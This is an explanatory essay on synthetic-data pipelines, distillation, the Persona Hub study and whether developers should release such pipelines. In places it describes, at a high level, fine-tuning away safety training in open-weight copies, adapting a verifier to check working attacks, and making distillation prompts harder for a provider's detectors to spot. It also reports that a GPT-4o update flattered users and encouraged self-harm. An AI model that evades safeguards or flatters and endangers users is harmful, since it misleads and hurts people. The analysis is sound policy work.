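# Releasing synthetic-data pipelines that let small models match frontier models on benchmarks: risks, benefits and developers' choices

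## What a synthetic-data pipeline is and what its developers can release

A synthetic-data pipeline is a set of prompts, programs and checks that uses one AI model, the teacher, to write training examples for another, the student. *Lecture 7* of Lambert's course on post-training defines synthetic data as any training data that another AI model generated at least in part, and warns that this definition is very broad. Some small students have matched much larger models on particular tests. The paper on one pipeline, Tencent's Persona Hub, warns that others could use it to copy the abilities of the leading models. Developers therefore have to decide how much of a pipeline to publish.

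### How developers train a model, and where synthetic data enters

A large language model is a program with millions to more than a trillion adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. In pre-training, developers train it on a huge body of text, adjusting the weights so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word). The resulting model continues text fluently but is a poor assistant, and post-training turns it into a useful one. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model further on questions paired with good answers so that it produces similar answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts at a task, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

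A fairly small set of examples does much to turn a text predictor into a model that can program. Poolside, a company that builds coding models, describes how it trained two of them in its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026). It pre-trained each model on more than 30 trillion tokens, then trained it on about 60 billion tokens of mixed chat, reasoning and coding examples, then made three passes over roughly 40 billion tokens of SFT data, and then used RL. Excluding RL, everything after pre-training comes to about 0.6% of the tokens.

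Developers use synthetic data at every stage of training. It made up about 13% of the pre-training mix for the smaller Poolside model, and most of it was existing documents rewritten by a model. For SFT, a teacher model wrote coding trajectories, which are full records of an AI agent's steps on one task. Lambert notes that models now help write the problems and check the answers in RL. Cost explains a good deal of this. He estimates that a human judgement of which answer is better costs between $1 and $10 or more, while a model's judgement costs less than a cent.

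### One problem through the pipeline

Suppose a developer wants a small model to do better at school arithmetic. The pipeline starts from seed material, which supplies variety and ties the output to real subject matter. In this example, the seed is one line from an old textbook: "A tank holds 40 litres and a quarter leaks out, so how much is left?" Real pipelines use far more seed material. *QVAC Genesis III* (2026) describes an open synthetic corpus for pre-training whose pipeline started from about 500,000 web passages that had passed a quality filter.

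A program then inserts the seed into a prompt template with instructions for a model to write a new problem that uses the same kind of arithmetic, is set in a given place and has two extra steps. With "a bus" as the place, the model returns, "A bus carries 40 passengers. At the first stop, a quarter of them get off and 6 people get on. At the second stop, half of those aboard get off. How many remain?" Changing the place to "a bakery" produces a different problem, so one seed can yield hundreds.

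Next the teacher solves the new problem and shows its working. Ten passengers leave and 30 stay, then 6 board, which makes 36, and half of 36 is 18. The teacher does not have to be the strongest model available. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which small students learned more from a weaker teacher's short reasoning than from the long reasoning of a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its date). The teacher can also be the same model as the student. In *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026), Qwen3 models generate several candidate answers to each question, filter them by verification, and train on those that pass.

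Teachers make mistakes, so the pipeline has to filter their solutions. *MatVerse* (2026), which describes a model for materials science, uses two methods. Where a reference answer exists, the teacher solves the problem without seeing it, and the pipeline keeps the solution only if the final answers match. The second method suits the bus problem, which is new and has no reference answer. The teacher solves it ten times independently, and the pipeline checks how many of the final answers agree. If nine solutions end in 18 and one ends in 15 because it leaves out the six people who boarded, the pipeline keeps the problem and adds a solution ending in 18 to the dataset. Agreement is weaker evidence than a reference answer, because ten solutions from one teacher can all contain the same mistake.

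For code, the filter can be much stricter, since a program either passes its tests or fails them. Poolside built tasks from about 236,000 real changes to public software projects. It kept a task only if the original programmer's solution passed the tests and an empty solution failed them, which removes tests that check nothing. After this and further quality filters, 30,000 to 60,000 tasks remained.

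A separate filter removes examples that resemble the public test on which the developer plans to measure the student. If that test contains the bus problem, a student trained on the problem will score well because it has already seen it. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes deleting every prompt that shared a run of 14 tokens or words with its test. This kind of filter misses paraphrases, and van Duijn and colleagues point out that a teacher may have memorised public tests and may reword their problems when asked for new ones.

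Then the student trains. In SFT, the training program adjusts the student's weights to reduce a quantity called the loss:

loss = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the problem, yₜ is the t-th token of the teacher's answer, and p is the probability the student assigns to that token given everything before it. If the teacher's token is "36" and the student assigns it a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the loss. After training raises the probability to 0.9, the token adds only 0.11.

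With RL, the student would attempt the problem many times, and a small program called a verifier would reward the attempts that end in 18. This requires a problem and a verifier, but no worked solution from a teacher.

Finally, developers test the student on problems it has not seen. A student that does well can become the teacher for another round, so van Duijn and colleagues draw the process as a loop.

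### Two meanings of distillation

Most people now use "distillation" to mean training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. The word also has an older, narrower meaning, from a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, in which the weaker model learns to match the stronger model's probabilities as well as its words.

In the bus problem, suppose that after the words "the bus now holds", the teacher gives 90% to "36", 7% to "30" and 3% to "46". The number 30 comes from forgetting the passengers who boarded, and 46 from forgetting those who left. A student trained on the text gets only "36", while one trained to match the probabilities also gets the 7% and the 3%, and so learns which wrong answers are near misses. In the narrower kind of distillation, the loss measures the distance between the two models' distributions at every position in the text. Van Duijn and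 colleagues show that when only text is available, the teacher's distribution is reduced to 100% on the one token it produced, and the loss becomes the ordinary SFT loss.

Matching probabilities takes access that outsiders rarely have. The student's developer needs the teacher's probability for every token in the vocabulary, at every position; Poolside's vocabulary has 100,352 tokens. The two models must also split text into the same tokens, as Lambert notes, so the method is used mainly within one company's family of models. Closed models are usually available only through an API, a paid connection that takes in text and sends text back. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* guide, users can request token probabilities only when they switch off the model's reasoning, and GPT-6 Astra does not allow reasoning to be switched off. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro,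 3.6 Flash)*, a thread on Google's developer forum, the user J_Kvt asked why the newest models had stopped returning probabilities and was told that this is intended. Anthropic has never offered them, according to an article that O'Reilly republished. But *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) found that 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to hundreds of models, returned probabilities on request, for a subset of tokens only.

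The large providers also show only a summary of the model's reasoning. The O'Reilly article reports that they do so partly to make distillation harder. Users of an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, can see the full probabilities and reasoning.

A developer who has only the teacher's text, without its probabilities, may lose a lot with plain SFT, but better methods recover much of the loss. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compared methods on four sets of competition mathematics, where the small student started at an average of 15.6% and its teacher scored 56.5%. SFT on the teacher's text raised the student to 17.3%. Another method also used only the teacher's text, but trained the student on its own attempts, graded with a checklist. It raised the student to 45.9%, closing about three quarters of the gap to the teacher. This result covers one small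 student in one subject, and the size of the gain may not carry over. Better methods also helped agents that operate a web browser. In *Teaching Agents in their Own Style*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) had a closed teacher correct the student's failed attempts from the first wrong step onward, and gained 5.5 to 10.7 percentage points over other ways of training the same students. Hiding probabilities is a modest obstacle to copying abilities in general, though it is a real one to the narrow kind of distillation.

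### What developers can release

A pipeline comes apart into pieces, and a developer can publish some and keep others.

| Part | In the bus example | What a stranger can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Seed prompts | The textbook lines and the list of places | Generate similar problems with any model, after writing the rest of the pipeline |
| Generator code | The templates, the program that calls the teacher, and the filters | Produce fresh data with a teacher and a subject of their own choosing |
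| Generated data | The bus problem and its worked solution, among many others | Train a student immediately, with no teacher; search the data for errors, bias or leaked test questions |
| Verifiers and task environments | The program that checks for 18; for agents, a simulated computer with tests | Train a model by RL on its own attempts; grade any model's answers |
| Student weights | The finished small model | Run it, modify it, or use it as a teacher |

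Generated data stays as good as the teacher model that wrote it, but generator code can produce better data later, with no further work from its author, if users connect it to a newer teacher. Verifiers matter more as reinforcement learning (RL) takes up a larger share of training. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that distillation helps less in RL, because a model has to learn from attempts that it generated itself, at its developer's expense.

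Releases called "open" can include very different items from this table. An open-weight release contains the trained parameters and perhaps nothing else. An open-data release adds the training data and the code that produced them; van Duijn and colleagues list BLOOM, Pythia and OLMo as models whose entire training process is public. Poolside's release is clearly open-weight, since anyone may download its smaller model under a permissive licence but the system that generated its synthetic data remains in-house. Poolside's report describes that system, including the order of generators and filters in each type of pipeline, so a competent team could build something similar but could not run Poolside's own. *QVAC Genesis III* goes further in one respect by printing all its prompt templates.

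People may be unable to use a part of a pipeline even after its developers publish it. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, distinguish availability from access, by which they mean the money, skill and infrastructure people need to use what is released. Code that depends on a company's private libraries is largely impossible to run. Weights can also be too expensive to run. They estimated in early 2025 that the processors needed to run the open-weight model DeepSeek V3 on one's own premises cost at least $256,000, while an 8-billion-parameter student distilled from its sister model R1 could run on a personal computer. Renting hardware lowers the first figure a great deal, but the comparison still explains why a good small student can spread further than the large model it learned from, and why generator code alone is of little use to someone who cannot pay for a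 teacher.

### Dual use, and three questions

In export control, "dual use" describes goods with both civil and military uses. For synthetic-data pipelines, the term has a narrower sense: the same tool is useful for research, for copying another company's model and for building a model for harmful purposes. In a statement that Interconnects quotes at length, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of illicitly extracting the abilities of its Claude models by distillation, but also called distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method" that leading companies routinely apply to their own models.

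Copying and misuse are separate concerns. A rival that trains a cheap customer-service model on Claude's answers may break Anthropic's terms of use without endangering anyone. A criminal who fine-tunes an open-weight model to write malicious software may copy nothing from a closed one. A pipeline can help with either because little of it depends on the subject. Almost nothing in the generator for the bus problem concerns buses or arithmetic. Someone could replace the textbook lines with descriptions of software flaws, and the check for 18 with a test of whether an attack works, and keep most of the rest. They would still need a teacher model that can answer and doesn't refuse, and a safe place to run the test. A general-purpose generator and a verifier for a dangerous skill therefore pose different risks, even when both come from the same project.

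A developer's choice about any of these parts depends on three questions. The first is whether publishing them narrows the gap between open-weight models and the best closed ones, which now lead by some months. The second is whether narrowing the gap is good or bad. More people could study, check and afford capable models, but more people could also misuse them, and the companies that paid for the original research would lose their advantage. The third is what developers have released or withheld when they faced this choice, and what reasons they gave.

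## Persona Hub: a small model at a GPT-4 score, and its authors' warning

In June 2024, researchers at the Seattle office of Tencent, the Chinese internet company, published *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas* (Ge, Chan and colleagues, 2024), which describes a synthetic-data pipeline and includes a warning about it on the first page. The pipeline uses Persona Hub, a collection of about a billion personas, or descriptions of imagined people in a sentence or two. The researchers used about a million of these to generate mathematics problems and trained a small model on them that matched two versions of GPT-4 on a well-known test. Tencent first released a small part of the collection, then several hundred million personas in February 2025.

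### How a persona changes the problem

A model given the same prompt a million times will write much the same problem each time. Random sampling adds only a little variety, according to Ge and colleagues. Earlier pipelines varied the prompt. Some started from existing examples, so their output stayed close to a limited seed set. Others worked through a list of topics, which is hard to compile in full outside a narrow subject.

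Ge and colleagues add a persona to the prompt. When they ask for a maths problem and name a moving company driver, the model writes one about whether a truck can finish a three-stop trip on one tank. Naming a chemical kinetics researcher produces a question about how long a compound takes to decay to a quarter of its concentration, and naming a musician produces one about the period of two combined sine waves. In the bus example, changing "a bus" to "a bakery" altered only the setting, but changing the persona also changes the mathematics, from simple division to exponential decay to trigonometry. The rest of the prompt can still vary, so the same persona can produce a geometry question or an Olympiad problem. Personas of professional mathematicians tend to produce harder problems because their descriptions name advanced concepts.

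The personas come from two steps. In Text-to-Persona, a program gives a model a web page and asks who is likely to read, write, like or dislike it. For example, guidelines on giving injections to children yield a pediatric nurse. Ge and colleagues ran this step over RedPajama v2, a public collection of web text. Text-to-Persona misses people who leave few traces on the web, so the second step, Persona-to-Persona, asks the model who has a close relationship with a given persona. The nurse leads to a chronically ill child, a colleague and a medical supplier. The researchers ran six rounds of this second step, citing the "six degrees of separation" theory that short chains of acquaintance connect any two people.

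They then removed near-duplicates in two passes. MinHash, a fast way to estimate how many words two texts share, flagged descriptions with a similarity of 0.9. An embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, flagged pairs whose meanings scored above 0.9 on a scale where 1 means identical. After they also filtered out poor descriptions, 1,015,863,523 personas remained. The 0.9 threshold is lenient, and they suggest 0.5 for anyone who needs fewer personas and more variety.

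Their evidence that this produces varied problems is fairly weak. They took 100 pairs of personas at each of several levels of similarity and compared the problems each pair produced. The problems were less alike than the personas. Even at a persona similarity of 0.9, most pairs of problems scored between 0.6 and 0.75. Ge and colleagues conclude that variety would hold at a billion problems, but a few hundred pairs can't rule out near-duplicates in a set that large, where each problem could closely match any of a billion others.

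Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025) independently tested Persona Hub in *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*, with mixed results. On all five measures, Persona Hub's synthetic user requests were more repetitive than two sets written by people. For example, a compression program, which shrinks repetitive text more, reduced the synthetic requests by a factor of 2.84, against 2.58 and 2.47 for the human sets. The researchers also had models answer creative-writing prompts in the role of a persona, using either the full description or only its first clause, such as "a PR manager". Personas made the answers more varied, especially with a larger model, but the short descriptions worked about as well as the full ones.

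Kambhatla and colleagues measured the wording of English text, mostly creative writing. Their finding may not carry over to mathematics, where the details of a chemist's specialty can change the equation in a problem. If it does, a plain list of occupations would give outsiders much of the benefit of a billion detailed descriptions.

### A million problems and their student

GPT-4 wrote 1.09 million problems, one per persona, without seeing any example problems. Chan, Wang and colleagues (2024) explain in a footnote to an earlier version of the paper that they stopped there because of GPT-4's cost, and that the full collection of personas could have yielded a billion problems. A newer model, gpt-4o, wrote the solutions. The researchers set aside 20,000 problems for testing and used the other 1.07 million for supervised fine-tuning of Qwen2-7B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company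 Alibaba.

Two mathematics experts checked 200 of the harder problems and found only seven invalid. They did not check the solutions, which were probably much less reliable. For the 20,000 test problems, the researchers collected two more solutions, one from gpt-4o writing a program and one from gpt-4-turbo, and kept a problem only if at least two of the three solutions agreed. About 11,600 problems remained, so for roughly 42% no two solutions matched. Some of those were presumably proofs, which have no single answer to compare. Even so, the researchers describe no such check on the training solutions, and the student model improved although a good share of them must have been wrong.

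The main test was MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems with reference answers. The researchers used no MATH problems to generate the data or train the model.

| Model | MATH (%) | Held-out synthetic problems (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct, Alibaba's own assistant version | 49.6* | 72.1 |
| Qwen2-72B-Instruct | 59.7* | 77.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview, November 2023 | 64.3 | not reported |
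| GPT-4 Turbo preview, January 2024 | 64.5 | not reported |
| **Qwen2-7B trained on the persona problems** | **64.9** | **79.4** |
| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | 73.4 | 88.1 |
| gpt-4o, May 2024, which wrote the solutions | 76.6 | 91.2 |

\* Possibly graded by a different method, according to Ge and colleagues.

OpenAI's *simple evals*, its public collection of test code and scores, lists the same MATH figures for the four GPT-4 models. The student solved 20 more of the 5,000 problems than the January preview, which is within chance variation, so the two were level.

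### How much the score supports

The student matched models that OpenAI had already overtaken twice. When the paper came out, the better of the two previews was five months old, and gpt-4o was almost 12 points ahead. The student was also not the first open-weight model to score that high. Ge and colleagues' comparison includes DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, which has 236 billion parameters, at 75.7%, though possibly under different grading. The new result was that a model with 7 billion parameters reached a score that had recently required a far larger one.

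The student also stayed well below its teacher. If it started as Qwen2-7B-Instruct, training on gpt-4o's solutions closed 15.3 points of a 27-point gap, or about 57%. The asterisk on the 49.6% makes that starting point uncertain. The other candidate is the base model, before any assistant training. The *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) lists its score as 44.2% with four worked examples in the prompt. Measured from that score, the student closed about 64% of the gap.

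Qwen2-7B was already unusually good at mathematics for its size. Alibaba's previous 7-billion-parameter model had scored 20.3% on MATH, and Meta's Llama-3-8B had scored 20.5%. Before training on Tencent's data, Qwen2-7B already had roughly two thirds of its final score. The researchers tried no other base model, and Llama-3-8B might have scored much lower after training on the same data.

The student beat Qwen2-7B-Instruct by only 7.3 points on the held-out synthetic problems, half its margin on MATH, even though these problems came from the same process as its training data and should have favoured it. The margin may be smaller partly because these problems were easier, which left less room to improve. The authors treat this test as a rough reference because its answers are unreliable and their model was probably the only one trained on such problems.

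I would put more weight on the fact that Ge and colleagues trained no student on a million problems written without personas. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the gain came mostly from variety or mostly from having a million solutions by a strong teacher.

The paper also gives samples of logic puzzles, user requests, encyclopedic articles, game characters and software tools, but the researchers trained and tested a student model only on mathematics.

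### "Dumped and easily replicated"

The warning concerns a larger operation than the experiment. Someone could use Persona Hub to imitate the requests of a huge range of users, then use those requests to distil a leading model. Ge and colleagues see "a high risk" that the model's knowledge and abilities would be "dumped and easily replicated", which would threaten the position of the most powerful models. They write that their mathematics result has already validated this.

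The Persona Hub experiment validates a small part of the paper's warning. It copied some skill in one subject, where problems have definite answers and a public test exists. The warning concerns nearly everything a model can do, and the researchers did not train a student model on general requests.

Ge and colleagues base their warning on the claim that leading models have similar architectures, so their "performance advantage primarily lies in their data". If so, anyone who can turn a model's answers into training data can close most of the gap with it, and developers will have to compete on better technology instead. They offer no measurement to support this claim. Models with similar architectures can still differ in size, computing power and training methods, and the experiment doesn't show which of these kept the student 11.7 points behind gpt-4o.

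A result from Alibaba three months later only partly fits the claim. *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that scored 83.6% on MATH, above gpt-4o's 76.6%. Much of the gain came from data. The team pre-trained the model on more than a trillion tokens of mathematical text, some of it written by their own earlier 72-billion-parameter model. But they also used reinforcement learning, with a reward model they had trained to score solutions. Yang and colleagues conclude that better data and training strategy can make up for size "to a certain extent". Their main teacher was a model they already owned, so a developer could pass gpt-4o's score on this test without the mass extraction that Tencent's researchers feared.

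Ge and colleagues also describe the risk in terms of compression. The public web text used to train large models contains about 10¹⁴ tokens and Persona Hub about 10¹⁰, so they call the collection a 10,000-fold compression of world knowledge, which a model can "decompress" by writing as each persona. The analogy is loose, because a sentence about a pediatric nurse contains almost none of what a nurse knows, and the model supplies the rest. The personas work more like an index to the model's knowledge, and the ratio of 10,000 doesn't measure how much of that knowledge anyone could recover.

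The Persona Hub paper acknowledges that the recovery is "generally lossy", meaning that some information is lost. Models invent facts, Persona Hub is at an early stage, and the breadth and quality of its output are still limited. The paper predicts that the losses will shrink as models improve, until nearly all of a model's memory can be extracted as text. The experiment doesn't test that forecast and shows only that the loss was sizeable in 2024.

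Most of the warning is about copying. The authors add that personas vary the style of generated text, which could make fake news and other machine-written text harder to detect. They don't discuss whether the method could help someone build a model for cyberattacks or other dangerous work.

### A staged release without a stated end

Ge and colleagues posted the paper on 28 June 2024. The first release followed two days later through the project's public repository, Tencent AI Lab's *persona-hub* (2024). The release contained 200,000 personas, about one in 5,000 of the full collection, and 175,000 generated samples, including 50,000 mathematics problems. Chan and colleagues wrote in the earlier version of the paper that they were "open to releasing more data" when they could better assess the risks.

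On 8 July, Tencent added editable prompt templates and demonstration code that generates new data with gpt-4o or an open-weight model. Tencent's terms limited the released data to research. The release list includes neither the student model's weights nor the full set of 1.07 million training problems.

This split fits poorly with the warning, because the danger the authors describe comes from the method, which they published: the questions that produce personas, the web collection they started from, working code, and the thresholds for removing duplicates. Another group could rebuild a large collection if it could pay for the model calls, but it might not need to. Generating five or six problems for each of the 200,000 released personas would match the number in Tencent's own experiment, with some loss of variety.

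A capable laboratory adopted the technique within months of the first release, even though more than 99.9% of the personas had been held back. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes how the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, used about 250,000 Persona Hub personas to have GPT-4o write mathematics, coding and instruction-following prompts. For *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), Ai2 generated about 230 million tokens of mathematics problems and solutions in the same way.

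In February 2025, Tencent released 370 million "expert personas", 1,850 times as many as in the first release and more than a third as many as in the original collection. These may well be the more sensitive kind, since the authors had found that personas with specialist knowledge of mathematics produce harder problems.

Neither the paper nor the repository explains the change. The version of the paper dated 8 May 2025 lists the new personas and drops the sentence about releasing more once the authors could assess the risks. It describes no assessment and leaves the warning and the discussion of ethics unchanged. The repository's 2024 front page describes the first release as initial but sets no condition for a second. The authors may have decided that the risk was small, or that other small models had made the question moot.

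The larger release has been used at least once outside the competition between leading laboratories. *BhashaKritika* (2025), a project on pre-training data for Indian languages, used it to derive 164.3 million personas with Indian settings, such as a young software engineer in Bangalore who goes to the gym at night. The project also applied Tencent's method to Indian-language web pages to create 50,000 more.

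Persona collections have since become easier to get. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026) describes collections that NVIDIA builds from census and administrative statistics. *MatrAIx* (2026), which simulates users to test products and software, assembled 8.3 billion persona records and released one million of them for research.

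## The case for holding pipelines back

One argument for holding pipelines back is that publishing one makes it cheaper to give other models an ability that only a few had. Some of those models reach people whom the original developer would have refused as customers, and the models run without that developer's monitoring and often without its safeguards. Nobody can withdraw a published pipeline if it causes harm. Another argument is that cheap copying shortens leading developers' head start and cuts the income that pays for frontier research and safety work.

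Most of the writing that supports these claims is about publishing AI research, releasing model weights, or distilling closed models without permission, rather than about synthetic-data pipelines. Some of it applies to pipelines better than the rest.

### Cheaper copying: the access and performance effects

In *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020) asked what happens when developers need less data to build a good model. They model performance as a function f(d) of the amount of data d, and treat simulated data as an extra amount c that raises performance to f(d + c). A developer can then reach the old performance with less real data, which they call the access effect, or use the same amount of real data to get a better model, which they call the performance effect.

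*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) applies the same idea to spending on computing power. In one of its examples, training a program to label photographs with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

This example uses invented numbers to show how the two effects work together. Suppose a model scores 10 × log₁₀(a × dollars spent), where a is efficiency, so each tenfold gain in efficiency adds 10 points. Models gain a dangerous ability, "Capability X", at 90 points. Three developers each have a fixed budget.

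| Efficiency (a) | Cost of Capability X | Hobbyist, $10,000 | Company, $1 million | Leader, $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 billion | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| 10 | $100 million | 50 | 70 | **90** |
| 1,000 | $1 million | 70 | **90** | 110 |
| 100,000 | $10,000 | **90** | 110 | 130 |

The falling cost of Capability X is the access effect, and the rising score in each developer's column is the performance effect. The company stays 20 points behind the leader, so the leader reaches every new ability first and is the only one to have it for a while. Pilz and colleagues argue that much depends on how long this period lasts. In that time, governments can tighten controls on laboratory materials, and the leader can use its better model to find software flaws before people can exploit them with weaker models. Pilz and colleagues are less hopeful about biology, where even a much better model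 may not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker one helped design.

In the table, everyone gets each efficiency gain at once. In practice, as Pilz and colleagues note, leading developers increasingly keep their advances to themselves. If only the leader has the first tenfold gain, the scores are 40, 60 and 90. If it then publishes the method, they become 50, 70 and 90. Publishing brings the others closer to Capability X without improving the leader's performance.

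A generator that draws on a stronger teacher could narrow the gap further. If it brought the company within 5 points of the best model on sale, and that model scored 90, the company would rise from 70 to 85, while the leader would have no stronger teacher to learn from. Pilz and colleagues describe a similar pattern in tasks with a performance ceiling, such as reading handwritten digits, where leaders stop improving and everyone else catches up. Here the ceiling is the teacher's performance, because a student that only imitates its teacher cannot surpass it.

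Real pipelines are less lopsided than this. Persona Hub's student finished 11.7 points behind its teacher on one test, and the Qwen3 models that learned from their own verified answers suggest that leaders can benefit from such methods too. Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, points out in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that distillation cannot copy a model wholesale. A developer can use it to speed up or skip some phases of training but still has to do the rest.

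### Copies without controls, and no way back

A company that sells access to its model through an API can refuse customers, monitor for misuse and close accounts, but it can do none of this with a copy on someone else's computer. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, explain that users of an open-weight model can switch off its external filters and fine-tune away its safety training. Experiments can measure how much of a teacher's safety training survives in a student model, but whatever the result, the company can't monitor how people use the student on their own computers.

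The argument that release is irreversible comes mainly from the debate over open model weights. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, write that open release has no "undo" function. A developer can publish a safer version, but nobody has to install it, and people who want the dangerous function have a reason not to. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, make the same point and add that licences do little to stop misuse after release. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o after an April 2025 update made the model flatter its users and encourage self-harm. OpenAI could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download over 3 million times a month.

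Releasing a pipeline is safer than releasing weights in some respects and riskier in others. Anyone with suitable hardware can use released weights the same day, but a pipeline needs a teacher model, a budget and a training run before it produces a capable model. If the teacher is closed, its owner can block the accounts that run the pipeline, which partly reverses the release. That isn't possible with an open-weight teacher. And because a pipeline improves with each new teacher, its author has to judge the risk of combining it with models that don't exist yet.

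The asymmetry between releasing and withholding still applies in full, because a developer can publish a withheld generator later but cannot withdraw a published one. Tencent could follow its first release of personas with a far larger one, but it could not have released the larger set first and then cut it back. This favours waiting when the risk is unclear. It doesn't settle how long to wait, and waiting achieves little once somebody else has published an equivalent.

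Seger and colleagues conclude only that some highly capable models will be too risky to release openly, "at least initially". They also call for separate standards for different combinations of components. Their list of components separates the code that creates synthetic data from the weights and the training data, so a developer could follow their approach and still publish a model while withholding that code.

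### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

Publishing a method can help both attackers and the people who build defences against it, so the case for restraint needs a reason to think that attackers will gain more. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) set out when this happens in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. They wrote after OpenAI had delayed releasing its full GPT-2 text generator for fear of mass-produced fake news. Critics had responded with arguments from computer security, where researchers normally disclose the flaws they find.

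An attacker gains from a publication only if they would not have got the knowledge anyway and can put it to use. The biggest gains therefore go to people who are skilled enough to apply an idea but not to discover it, a range that Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". Who falls in this zone depends on the form of the publication. Experts can rebuild code from a good paper, so releasing the code as well mainly helps people with less skill.

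Defenders gain under the same two conditions, but they also need a working fix that they can spread cheaply. They usually have one for software flaws, because programmers can often write a patch within weeks and automatic updates deliver it. A flaw in a lock may have no cheap fix. In 2003, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system.

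Shevlane and Dafoe think that AI misuse often resembles the locks, because it exploits social habits that people cannot easily give up. Criminals have used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone, and society has no quick fix for the habit of recognising people by their voices. They tentatively conclude that publication will help attackers more than defenders in a significant fraction of AI research, and more often than in computer security.

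Whether releasing a pipeline helps attackers more than defenders depends on what it trains models to do. A pipeline that trains models to find software flaws helps attackers, but defenders can also use it to find and patch those flaws. One that trains models to write convincing fraudulent messages offers defenders much less. Large companies could probably have built either pipeline themselves, so publication adds little to their defences, while a moderately skilled criminal group may gain a great deal. The case for restraint is therefore strongest when there is no easy fix and the likely attackers are skilled enough to use a pipeline but not to build one.

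### The leaders' income and head start

In *AI Distillation Attacks*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argues that copying models weakens the commercial reason to invest in developing them. OpenAI and Anthropic have together spent over $18 billion on computing power for research and development since 2024. Suppose a developer spends $600 million on a model that clears $100 million a month until an equivalent appears, and nothing afterwards. The developer breaks even after six months, but if the equivalent appears after four, it loses $200 million, and investors may hesitate to fund the next model.

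A shorter lead also leaves less time for caution. In *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, an opinion article in a student journal, Hansen (2026) argues that a wider gap between American and foreign models would let American companies slow down and test more thoroughly. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), emphasizes timing, because AI may soon speed up AI research and a rival who copies a strong model just before that point could keep pace from then on.

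This part of the case is weaker than the rest. Tucker and colleagues found that efficiency gains may help established companies most, because they have the customers and products to profit from a better model. A change that makes users 5% more active is worth far more to a company with a hundred million users than to one with a thousand. IAPS concedes that a teacher model's outputs don't always improve a student model and may do little for reinforcement learning. A head start also doesn't guarantee caution. A company six months ahead can spend the time on safety tests or on extending its lead, and neither Hansen nor CNAS offers evidence that it would choose the tests.

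### What the laboratories object to

The leading laboratories have made several of these arguments themselves when complaining about rivals who distil their models without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It argues that illicitly distilled models give rivals powerful abilities at a fraction of the cost, undermine American export controls on advanced chips, and are unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards.

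Much of the complaint concerns permission. In *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, lists synthetic data generation as one method of adversarial distillation. The description of this method would fit almost any pipeline, but the Forum accepts the same procedure inside a company, or with an open model whose licence permits it. CNAS limits its definition to unauthorised access on behalf of a foreign adversary, and lists Ai2's open-weight model Olmo 3 among the legitimate uses of distillation. Toner reports that most people in the field also accept academic distillation, as long as the researchers aren't building a commercial competitor.

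| Complaint | Does it cover a published pipeline? |
|---|---|
| False accounts and evasion of regional blocks | No. Users can run the pipeline through an honest account or with an open-weight teacher. |
| Breach of the provider's terms | Only if someone runs it on a model whose terms forbid this use. |
| Copies that lack safeguards | Yes, if it transfers a dangerous ability, whichever teacher it uses. |
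| Rivals who save time and money | Yes, and the savings go to everyone else as well. |
| Weaker export controls | Partly. It may reduce the computing power a developer needs, but training still takes chips. |

A published pipeline could also make abuse of an API harder to detect. Anthropic looks for huge volumes of similar prompts aimed at a narrow set of abilities. Persona Hub would make those prompts more varied, although the results of Kambhatla and colleagues suggest it would not fully hide their similarity. Nobody has shown that it would evade a provider's detectors, but a developer with a similar generator could test this privately with a provider before publishing.

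### Is the motive commercial?

Critics reply that the companies are protecting their profits. *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), from a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, attributes the campaign to anxiety about losing a competitive advantage and alleges a double standard. Researchers at Stanford and Berkeley trained the models Alpaca and Vicuna on output from OpenAI's GPT models without facing charges of theft. Anthropic itself agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books. The paper also cites Cursor, an American coding tool whose maker built a model on China's Kimi K2.5, but this example is weaker because Kimi's developer had chosen to publish the weights.

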